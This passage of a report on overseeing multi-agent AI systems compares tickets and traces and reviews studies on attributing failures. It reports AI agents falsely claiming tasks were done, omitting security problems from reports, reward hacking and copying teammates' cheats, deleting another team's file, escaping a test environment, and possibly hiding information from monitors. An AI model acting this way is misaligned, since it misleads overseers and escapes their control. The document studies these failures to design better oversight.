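| Chen and colleagues | 220, with complete inputs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
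| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The figures for Liao and colleagues combine their two subsets, weighted by size. The conditions differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Luo and colleagues (on Who&When) and Chen and colleagues (in the result shown) gave the model the correct answer to the task, which makes an error easier to find. Liao and colleagues withheld the answer, and an investigator often won't have it either.

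The long runs are probably closest to the work companies now give agents. On a sample of 200 long runs, the best of five models named the right agent in 64.5 per cent of cases, and the best result for naming the right step was 31.5 per cent. Always naming the role most often to blame in each group of tasks would have scored 40.3 per cent, so the 51.1 per cent in the table is less impressive than it looks.

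Some of these errors come from the question itself. When two people independently labelled the same long run, they agreed on the role in 66.1 per cent of cases and on the exact step in 40.3 per cent. In 38.1 per cent, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. The labellers were computer science graduate students who had the entire log and knew how the run had ended. Two experts later settled the disagreements, and the team removed cases it could not resolve. If people who read a complete log often choose different steps, an investigator shouldn't expect to find a single clear answer in it.

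Fuller logs still help. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their logs, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66 to 54 per cent, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30 to 17 per cent. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures, whose logs contain only outputs. In the payment example, an investigator can learn little from the reviewer's answer that the change is correct without also reading what the lead had sent it. If a company keeps the default settings, which leave message content out of traces, the traces will be much less useful for attributing failures.

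### The same log can blame different agents

Suppose the investigator agent wrongly concludes that only card payments are charged twice. The coder fixes the problem only for card payments, and the reviewer approves the change. Which agent was responsible?

Under the rule Zhang, Yin and colleagues use, the investigator is to blame, because correcting its conclusion would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because under their rule, if a later agent has the job of catching such mistakes, the failure becomes inevitable only when that agent misses one. The log fits both answers, so the company can choose between them only if it has decided what it expected the reviewer to check.

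*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three obstacles to finding the cause of a failure. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but hard to interpret, or the harm may have emerged from many actions that were each reasonable. In the last case, investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group. Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping would address the other two. That seems too optimistic for a record that is complete but hard to interpret, given how often the human labellers disagreed.

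Their proposal on ownership is more convincing. They advise organisations to assign accountability in advance to roles, such as the system's owner or the person with authority to approve, so that it doesn't depend on finding the one step that went wrong. A ticket's owner field did this by making Nadia answerable for the repair, whether the mistake was hers, Owen's or the bank's.

Traces and tickets are more evenly matched on why a decision was made, because a trace can hold more of the reasons. But the handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one trace can support several causal explanations, and that a complete trace can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation". Part of the reasoning may also be missing, because many companies that sell models don't reveal the text a model produces while it is thinking. A mistake in that text may become visible only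 several steps later. Reid and colleagues point out that even when the reasoning is visible, it doesn't always match the strategy the model follows.

People's explanations can be just as unreliable, but an investigator can question Nadia, and she may remember that the team discussed refunds in a meeting. With agents, the investigator can instead restart the run from a suspect step and see what changes. When Chen and colleagues tried this, step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The gain is small, but it comes from experimenting on the system rather than rereading the same text.

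### Could agents' messages become unreadable?

All of this assumes that a person can understand what the agents wrote. Reid and colleagues argue that this may not last. Today's agents use human language largely because their models learned from human writing. But developers now also train models to complete tasks, and if a denser way of writing helps with that, training may favour it even if nobody intends it to. If developers also penalise messages that a monitor flags, a model may learn to put the same information in a form the monitor doesn't recognise. A company that buys agents can't do much about either problem, because the model's developer controls the training.

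Reid and colleagues present this prediction as an open problem. The systems described earlier that exchange caches of numbers make it plausible, because they show that agents can work together without readable messages. But researchers designed those systems that way, so they don't show that ordinary agents are drifting towards unreadable messages by themselves.

People have observed agents adopting a convention that was easy to read but false. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested that the list had been exported, instead of replying that there was no list. Every agent that came across the file then took it as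 proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist.

The agents took the file's name to mean that they had the list, although the file was empty. An overseer who looked only at the names of shared files could have made the same mistake. Nothing had to be decoded, so for now the evidence gives companies more reason to record which agent created a file, and from what source, than to fear a secret language.

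Some precautions would help with both. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed, readable fields for each hand-off, including the sender, the recipient and the delegated task. They also suggest having software paraphrase messages before delivery, which can block many but not all hidden signals. They further suggest keeping readability monitors' scores out of training. A company could also test the prediction by giving outsiders a sample of its agents' messages every few months and measuring how many they can explain.

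### How long it takes to read a log

Even a perfectly readable log takes time to read. As an illustration, suppose a company runs 100 agents, each agent takes 200 steps a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to understand a step:

100 × 200 × 30 seconds = 600,000 seconds ≈ 167 hours

The company would need 21 people reading for eight hours a day just to keep up with the agents.

The assumed 30 seconds a step may be optimistic. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84.3 hours on logs totalling about 4,100 steps, or roughly 74 seconds a step. They had to diagnose each failure, sometimes by visiting the websites an agent had used, so they worked more slowly than someone only following events would. At their pace, the daily reading would take about 410 hours, and the company would need more than 50 readers.

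No sensible company would read everything. If it had reason to suspect five of the 100 agents, one person could read their 1,000 steps in a little over eight hours. A manager could pick those five in a few minutes from the titles, owners and states on a ticket board, but would need some other way to choose them if there were only traces.

Sometimes investigators have to work with a very large log. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all once, at 30 seconds each, would take 583 hours. Repeated passes kept turning up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

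### Summaries, search and AI reviewers

Supporters of traces can reply that people don't have to read the logs themselves, because software can summarise them, find the relevant parts, or judge what went wrong.

A summary saves the most time, but it can leave out the one detail that matters, as Luo and colleagues warn about compressed logs in general. Shi and DiFranzo add that the agent that did the work may also write the summary that justifies it. In LongRCA Bench, a model wrote factual summaries to help human labellers find their way through each run, but the labellers had to base every judgment on the original record. The paper's automatic method also uses summaries to pick out suspect steps, then retrieves their full text. When evenly spaced excerpts replaced this selection, step accuracy fell from 28 to 22 per cent, though with 200 runs the drop could be due to chance. This is some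 evidence that AI-written summaries work as an index. The experiments did not measure how often a summary was wrong or omitted the decisive step, which a manager who reads only the summary would need to know.

Search looks more promising, particularly when it follows hand-offs. Luo and colleagues start with the final result, follow task assignments and repeated details back through the log, and keep the linked steps. On long runs with several agents, this cut the text to 40 per cent of its original size. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, it also found the right step more often than the same model did with the full text:

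| Test | Full text | Text selected by hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 39.1% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | 19.3% | 23.6% |

A record of who gave which task to whom therefore helps a machine reader, much as it helped the people who used tickets. But the method can follow only the links in the log, so if an agent acts on something it read in a file and the log doesn't connect the two, the search may never reach the source.

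AI reviewers go further and propose an explanation, but their accuracy depends heavily on how they are asked. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a model that read the log and gave its verdict directly found the right step in about 2 to 4 per cent of cases, while one following a structured procedure found it in 28 to 31 per cent.

Raj and colleagues tested reviewers on 50 failed runs, with a median log length of 286,000 tokens. The reviewer had to classify the first error that mattered in each run. They scored the classifications with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls with both missed and wrong classifications. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 at first, and 0.608 when they repeatedly told it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. The extra searching made no difference on the largest third of the logs.

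Other ways of putting more resources into the review helped less. On a separate set of 148 runs, four independent answers from Opus 4.8, combined by majority vote, scored lower than a single answer (0.430 against 0.482). Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model, did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5. On short logs, where the reviewer had already read nearly everything, telling it to keep searching sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer. GPT-5.5's score, for example, fell from 0.516 to 0.437 on part of Who&When.

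Reviewing runs this way is affordable. The four rounds of searching cost $3.43 a run with Opus 4.8 on the set of 148, so reviewing 100 such runs a day would cost $343, far less than 21 salaries. The more serious problem is that a reviewer can miss much of what it should report. In one evaluation, Opus 4.8 had to recognise runs that had failed because of a defect in the test itself rather than the agent. It was right every time it reported such a defect, but it found only 5 per cent of them on the first attempt and half after further searching. A manager could reasonably act on that reviewer's warnings, but she could conclude very little from the absence of one.

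In nearly all of these tests, an AI reviewer names the wrong step at least half the time. It can still save an investigator days of work by suggesting where to begin, provided she checks the original record before blaming anyone. Better models may well score higher. But a reviewer that always produces an explanation may give a convincing one even when the record doesn't contain the answer.

### An experiment to settle the question

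Most of these studies compare ways of finding a mistake. They don't test whether auditors can tell who owned the work, who authorised it and why when the same jobs are recorded as tickets or as traces. Reid and colleagues suggest part of such a test. They advise companies to sample finished jobs and have reviewers reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have stepped in. The company would then measure the reviewers' accuracy, time, missed hand-offs and confidence.

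Researchers could turn this into a controlled experiment. They would prepare agent jobs for which they know the true answers because they arranged them. In some, the right person approves the exact version that the agents release. In others, the approval covers an earlier version, comes from someone without authority, or never happens. Some of the reasons would come from a meeting that no software recorded. The researchers would then randomly give each auditor one of three kinds of record:

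- Tickets only, with an owner, an approval and a short reason.
- Complete traces only, with search and an AI reviewer.
- Complete traces together with the short ticket.

Every auditor would have the same amount of time, perhaps 20 minutes per job, and could answer "the record doesn't show this". The researchers should separately count how often auditors name an approver for a change nobody approved, because that error would do the most damage in a real audit. They would need about 120 independent answers for each kind of record to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 85 per cent correct.

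If auditors with traces alone identified who owned and approved the work as accurately as those who also had the ticket, companies could drop the ticket. If they could tell what the agents had done but kept naming the wrong approver, the ticket would be worth keeping however good the trace became. The researchers should also repeat the test with agents that have worked together for several months, since their messages may by then be harder for an outsider to follow.

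## Do agents report progress truthfully and check each other's work?

A short ticket helps an auditor only if "Done" and "Approved" still mean what they did when people wrote them. The evidence so far suggests that agents' reports of failure are more trustworthy than their reports of success, and that teams of agents often don't check their combined result unless one of them is responsible for it.

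### Completing a record after the fact

People don't always fill in records at the right time either. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes an office that paid the bills for several sites of a large corporation. The staff compared each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and a list of the goods that had arrived before paying it. Outside auditors might ask for the files at any time, so they had to make sense to "critical strangers".

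A supplier sent an overdue invoice for two items from an order of eight. The office's copy of the order was missing. All eight items had arrived, but the files showed payment for only two of the others. That left six apparently unpaid, although the supplier described the payment for two as the final one.

The clerk then noticed that one of the paid invoices was missing page 1. Page 2 included $117 in tax, too much for the single item listed there. Page 1 must have listed the four other items, so the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to ask the supplier for page 1 and to promise payment of the overdue invoice. The office paid as though the record were complete and filled in the missing documents afterwards.

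Suchman denies that workers who do this "fake" an orderly record. The clerk first used evidence from the supplier and the receiving department to find out what had happened. If the tax had matched the item on page 2, she might have concluded that the office still owed money for the other four. Someone who makes a false report writes down a conclusion without evidence, or despite evidence against it.

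The time of an entry doesn't settle whether it repairs the record or falsifies it. Suppose Ruth approves the payment fix by telephone and an agent adds her approval to the ticket an hour later. If she has confirmed the approval, the agent has repaired the record, though the entry should show when it was made. But if an agent fills in her name because the form rejects an empty field, the report is false even if the agent enters it promptly.

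### Why people correct a status

The accounting office searched its files because a supplier wanted to be paid. Otherwise, page 1 might have stayed missing for years. This suggests that people may correct a record's status mainly because the next worker depends on it and will come back to them if it is wrong.

The field studies mostly support this. The operators in Bernstein's phone factory kept an accurate count for running the line, but gave their managers a smoothed one. At Microsoft, the two bug records that people forgot to close probably had nobody waiting for them.

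None of these studies tested whether a record becomes less accurate when nobody depends on it any more, so other explanations remain possible. The factory's operators, for instance, also had a reason to mislead their managers.

Agents also depend on each other's records. An agent that resumes a long job in a new session has to rely on what the previous session wrote down. It will correct an error in that record only if it runs into trouble, recognises the cause and goes back to it. The AI Village agents that searched for an invented contact list ran into trouble but didn't recognise the cause.

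### How often completion reports are wrong

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. It reports that in several cases an agent said it had completed a task when the system's state showed it had not. *When AI Agents Go Rogue in Real World Tests*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes one of these cases. Someone other than the agent's owner asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its own email program and reported "Email account RESET completed", although the mailbox was unchanged.

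Such cases show that false completion reports happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared each of 435 reports, taken from real conversations between developers and coding agents, with the record of what the agent had done beforehand. In 162 reports (37 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

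They also classified 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of these, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request hadn't changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one.

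*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Zhang found a severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 coding sessions, some of which came from the same public collection. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, including a wrong number of to-do items. Zhang's severe cases are more worrying for an auditor, since some agents claimed that a review agent had approved their work when it had not.

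Many false reports are probably mistakes. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside program restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after checking the database while the repair was still working. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. The coder in the payment example could make the same mistake by sending one test payment when the bank happened to answer quickly.

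Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built and improved other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success conflicted with the records. The sample is small, but it suggests that Owen should use his limited time to check tickets marked "Done" and take most reports of failure at face value.

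Reports also leave things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) put the same questions about 37 tasks to an AI observer, once with the full record of the work and once with only the agents' reports and the user's instructions. The share of questions it could answer was 40.7 percentage points lower with only the reports and instructions. Agents disclosed far more when asked directly than in their routine reports, so a manager who is unsure about a ticket can usefully ask in the comments.

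Agents sometimes leave serious problems out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where a planted file had the same name as a trusted program component and could run in its place. The planted code ran in 62 trials. The agents showed they were aware of a risk in 46 of these, but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports, and a few of those falsely denied that the code had run. The researchers discovered this from file-system logs that the agents did not control.

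Software can catch many of these errors if it has the trace. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each with the earlier record. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60 per cent when it was just asked to look for unfaithful claims. The team also wrote the labels used to test the detector, so it may do worse elsewhere. Still, checking whether a particular test ran is much easier than finding the decisive error in a failed run.

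### Cheating rates across models

An agent can also get its work accepted by exploiting a flaw in the check, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

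The table draws on Gray Swan's page and on figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
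| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

How much an overseer can trust a ticket marked "done" therefore depends heavily on which model did the work, and the ticket may not identify the model. The difference between 0.8 and 50.9 per cent is too large to be chance, though the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 could easily be. A company's own cheating rate will depend on how often its tasks offer a shortcut, so it can't assume that any of these figures applies to it.

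The tracker counts cheating, not lying about it, and an agent that takes a shortcut may still describe it honestly. Other tests give little reason to expect such honesty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

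### When every part is done and nobody checks the whole

A second agent could catch some of these errors. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether teams do so. In their main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

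It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating each sepsis patient cost $4,000. Treating 27 of them would cost $108,000, or $1,080 for each of the 100 patients, before any spending on the rest.

One agent working alone usually made more cautious choices than a team of a project manager and eight coders running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

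Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed less often that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each coder could truthfully mark its own part "Done", and a manager who saw eight such tickets would naturally assume that someone had tested the parts together.

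The researchers then changed how the team worked. The middle column below shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, discovery and repair |
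|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having one helped mostly through more testing and repair. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly changed how often agents tested, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Using both was the most reliable.

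Ordinary review by separate agents, fellow coders or the project manager did not close the gap, and asking reviewers to look for safety problems didn't reliably help. These teams separated duties by having a different agent approve each piece of work, but the overall result was no safer. An overseer who sees two names on a ticket still has to find out what the second agent was responsible for checking.

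The explanation is less certain than the effect of the lead. The researchers didn't control whether agents tested the program, so something else may have caused both the testing and the better results. They also used an AI model to label the agents' behaviour, and gave it the outcome of each run. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. All the models came from Anthropic.

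### Cheats that spread through a shared record

A board also shows agents which rules other agents have broken without consequence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see how they respond to this information. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

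In the team experiments, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code. Most entries had a label, "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. The file was much like a ticket board with links to finished work. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
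|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the label clearly mattered, and agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their reasoning as grounds for copying the cheat. The rule for acceptance also had an effect. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it.

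Human workers who depend on a record have a reason to correct a bad entry, but Vaid's agents, which also depended on the record, treated the bad entry as an example to follow. Suppose an agent makes the test for duplicate charges pass by hard-coding the expected answer for one particular order, and the ticket moves to "Done". An agent that later works on refunds may read that ticket, learn how to get past a test, and conclude that the company accepts this.

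Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure an honest agent's warning reaches the other agents before the work is accepted. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating, while a note placed in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference. On a ticket board, a warning left in one ticket's history may have little effect on agents working on other tickets.

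An auditor wants to keep rejected cheats on the board as evidence, but agents that read the board may copy them. A company could keep them in a log that agents can't read, although Vaid didn't test whether hiding the cheats stops them from spreading.

Starting a new session for each ticket, as Symphony does, may also reduce cheating. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

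Honest work could never pass in these experiments, which made cheating tempting, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a company should test the models it uses on its own board.

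### What a steady rate of reversals can reveal

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change declined slightly at one software company. If agents misreport and copy each other's cheats, a company that relies on them might expect that share to rise. The study followed 802 developers at the company, whose chief technology officer had asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all pull requests as AI-authored.

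This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If agents had often broken the product in obvious ways, developers would have had to undo many more changes. He and colleagues also found no sign that authors were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the week or two after an AI-authored change.

However, a fault leads to a reversal only if somebody notices it, traces it to the change and decides to undo that change rather than repair it with another. If *d* is the share of changes that are faulty, *q* the share of those faults that people notice and trace, and *u* the share of those that they undo, the share reversed is

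*r* = *d* × *q* × *u*

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 5 per cent are faulty, and people notice 60 per cent of the faults and undo 40 per cent of those they notice. They reverse 12 changes, or 1.2 per cent of the total, and miss 20 faults. Now suppose the company makes 2,000 changes, 7.5 per cent are faulty, and people notice only 40 per cent of the faults but still undo 40 per cent of those they notice. They reverse 24 changes, which is again 1.2 per cent of the total, but miss 90 faults.

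These numbers are invented, and others would give a better result. For example, automated reviewers may stop more faults before release, which would lower *d*. The reversal rate alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. In Jiang and Lysenko's data, nobody reopened any of the 25 issues with wrong fixes, so a similar measure based on reopened issues would have missed them all.

At the company He and colleagues studied, people had less opportunity to notice faults during review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

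| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Among pull requests reviewed by a person, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 to 31 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but approved twice as many without comment, though a reviewer can read carefully and leave no comment. A board that displays only "Approved" would not show the fall in the share of reviews with comments.

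The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so others may not have gone as far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, though it had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

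Adding AI reviewers may not give people enough time to catch up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so many changes. Its interviews suggest that developers often adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

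## Rebuilding each oversight function: a worked example

To restore what its manager and auditors lost when nobody opened a ticket, the online shop in the payment example needs a short record, because reviewers who already have too much to read won't maintain a long one for an auditor's sake. Software should fill in most of the fields, and people should fill in only those that they alone can decide.

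The record proposed here serves all seven oversight functions. Researchers have tested some of its parts, mostly in small studies or simulations, but none of those studies tested the whole record.

### Who writes each field

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until someone names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, three separately written records agree. The agent's log names a permission, the authorisation server's log shows that a user approved it for that recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery four seconds later. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation in the agent's own chat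 window, and the authorisation server has no matching permission. If that server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim.

The payment record also has several writers, so that an auditor can compare what they wrote.

| Field | Who writes it, and when | What an auditor can check it against | Oversight function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | The ticket system, when the ticket opens. Other systems copy it into every trace and release | The release system's list of changes | Find patterns over time |
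| Accountable person | The ticket system proposes the developer on duty, who accepts | The duty rota | Find the owner |
| Status | The ticket system, when a test, review, release or payment count changes | The logs of those systems | See outstanding work |
| Priority and hold | A person, at any time. Agents can read these fields but can't change them | The orchestrator's log of when each job started | Stop or reorder work |
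| Cause and reason | An agent writes a draft. The accountable person corrects it before the review | The trace, and a test that reproduces the fault | Learn the reasons |
| Second check | The reviewer, at the end of each review | The version the reviewer opened and the tests that followed | Rely on a second check |
| Approval | The release manager, in the release system, before the release | The version that went live | Confirm authorisation |
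| Result | The payment system, 24 hours after the release | Customers' complaints and the bank's statement | See outstanding work |

*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a similar division of fields on a task board for agents. The coordinating agent writes each task's description, owners and resolution, while the software that runs the agents keeps the status of each run, so an agent that updates the board can't overwrite the status of a run still in progress.

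### The completed record

Here is the payment fault again, with invented times. The codes 7c1e and a94f identify exact versions of the program.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 2107: some customers pay twice. The monitoring agent opened it at 09:05 |
| Accountable person | Nadia accepted at 09:08 |
| Priority | Urgent (payments manager, 09:10) |
| Hold | No refunds until finance has checked the amounts (payments manager, 09:12). Case 2108 covers the refunds |
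| Cause | The service repeats a request when the bank is slow, and the bank treats the repeat as a new payment. A test reproduced this at 09:14 |
| Reason for the fix | Both requests will carry one reference number. We rejected a longer wait for the bank because customers would leave the checkout (agent's draft, Nadia's correction, 09:26) |
| Second check | 10:02, Owen returned 7c1e: "What if the customer cancels between the two requests?" 10:20, Owen accepted a94f, which passes a new test for this |
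| Approval | 10:35, Ruth approved the release of a94f. Effect on her screen: "Changes all payments. Sends no refunds. Rollback takes 5 minutes" |
| Release | 10:36, a94f went live (release system) |
| Result | 11 duplicate charges in the 24 hours before the release, none in the 24 hours after (payment system) |
| Status | Closed at 10:36 the next day. Reopens if a duplicate charge appears within two weeks |

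A manager can read this in about a minute. The link to the trace is there for anyone who needs the details.

The repair took 91 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for the agents alone and almost six and a half hours with the original tickets. At 11 duplicate charges a day, the extra 66 minutes would let through half a duplicate charge on average. Owen's question about cancellations was well worth that delay. If there were hundreds of duplicate charges an hour, the company could let Ruth approve the change first and have Owen review it that afternoon, as long as the record showed which came first.

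| Design choice | Delay in this example | People's attention | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status from tests and system state | None before the release, then a day before the ticket closes | Engineers have to write the test and connect the systems | Proposal, in response to a documented failure |
| One accountable person | None, because the agents start work meanwhile | Nadia has to follow the job closely enough to answer for it | Proposal. Researchers have tested a named lead among agents |
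| Second check by a person | 52 minutes, including the agents' second attempt | About 20 minutes for Owen | Studies show that reviewers' scrutiny can decline. Nobody has tested this form |
| Approval before the release | 15 minutes | About 3 minutes for Ruth | Shaw tested recording before acting. The approval screen is a proposal |
| Queue with holds | None unless someone uses it | A few minutes a day for the manager | Symphony can stop work from a board. The protected hold field is a proposal |
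| Short reasons | None, because Nadia writes while tests run | About 2 minutes for Nadia | Hunt and colleagues tested checklists for agents, but not for auditors |

### Statuses that depend on success

*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task board at Corvic, a company whose agents work with data. In one case study, agents delegated 16 jobs, most of which involved turning source files into finished documents. Three jobs ended in errors, one of them on its first call to a language model, but the board showed all three as "done".

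The system marked a task "done" as soon as the worker stopped, whatever the reason, so the status could be false even though no agent had misreported anything. So it isn't enough for infrastructure to write the status. The status has to depend on something that happens only when the work has succeeded.

In the payment record, a fix is ready for review only if the test that reproduces the fault fails on the old version and passes on the new one. An agent could still cheat on the test, so the ticket closes only after the payment system has counted no duplicate charges for a day. The agents must not be able to change that count.

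Many jobs have no such count. If agents redesign the checkout page, a person has to decide whether the work is finished, and the status should include that person's name. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that a record never use "verified" on its own. It should identify who or what checked the work, what evidence they used, how separate the checker was from the agent, and when the checking stopped.

### One person who answers for the task

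Corvic's board lists the agents assigned to a task and every agent that has written to it, but it has no field for a person accountable for the result. The payment record always names exactly one such person. As with the controllers' paper strips, that person remains responsible until somebody else accepts the responsibility.

Naming a safety lead made teams of agents more likely to test their combined work, but that lead was an agent, and a person may not be able to follow the details as closely. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers supervised several coding agents at once, for 20 minutes with a planning tool and live dashboard and for 20 minutes without them. They completed an average of 5.7 of the six tickets with the tools and 4.2 without. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.2 with the tools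 and 3.6 without.

Their sense of control hardly changed (3.9 and 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance), and neither did their perceived success in redirecting agents. Some said they knew the work less well because they no longer had to piece together each agent's progress themselves. The study did not include code review, so it can't show whether they would have caught mistakes.

Nadia could probably keep track of far more tickets than she could answer for, so the company should limit how many open tickets are in one person's name. No study gives the right number, but the company could start with three or four and raise the limit only while people can still explain their tickets when asked.

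### Approval before steps that are hard to undo

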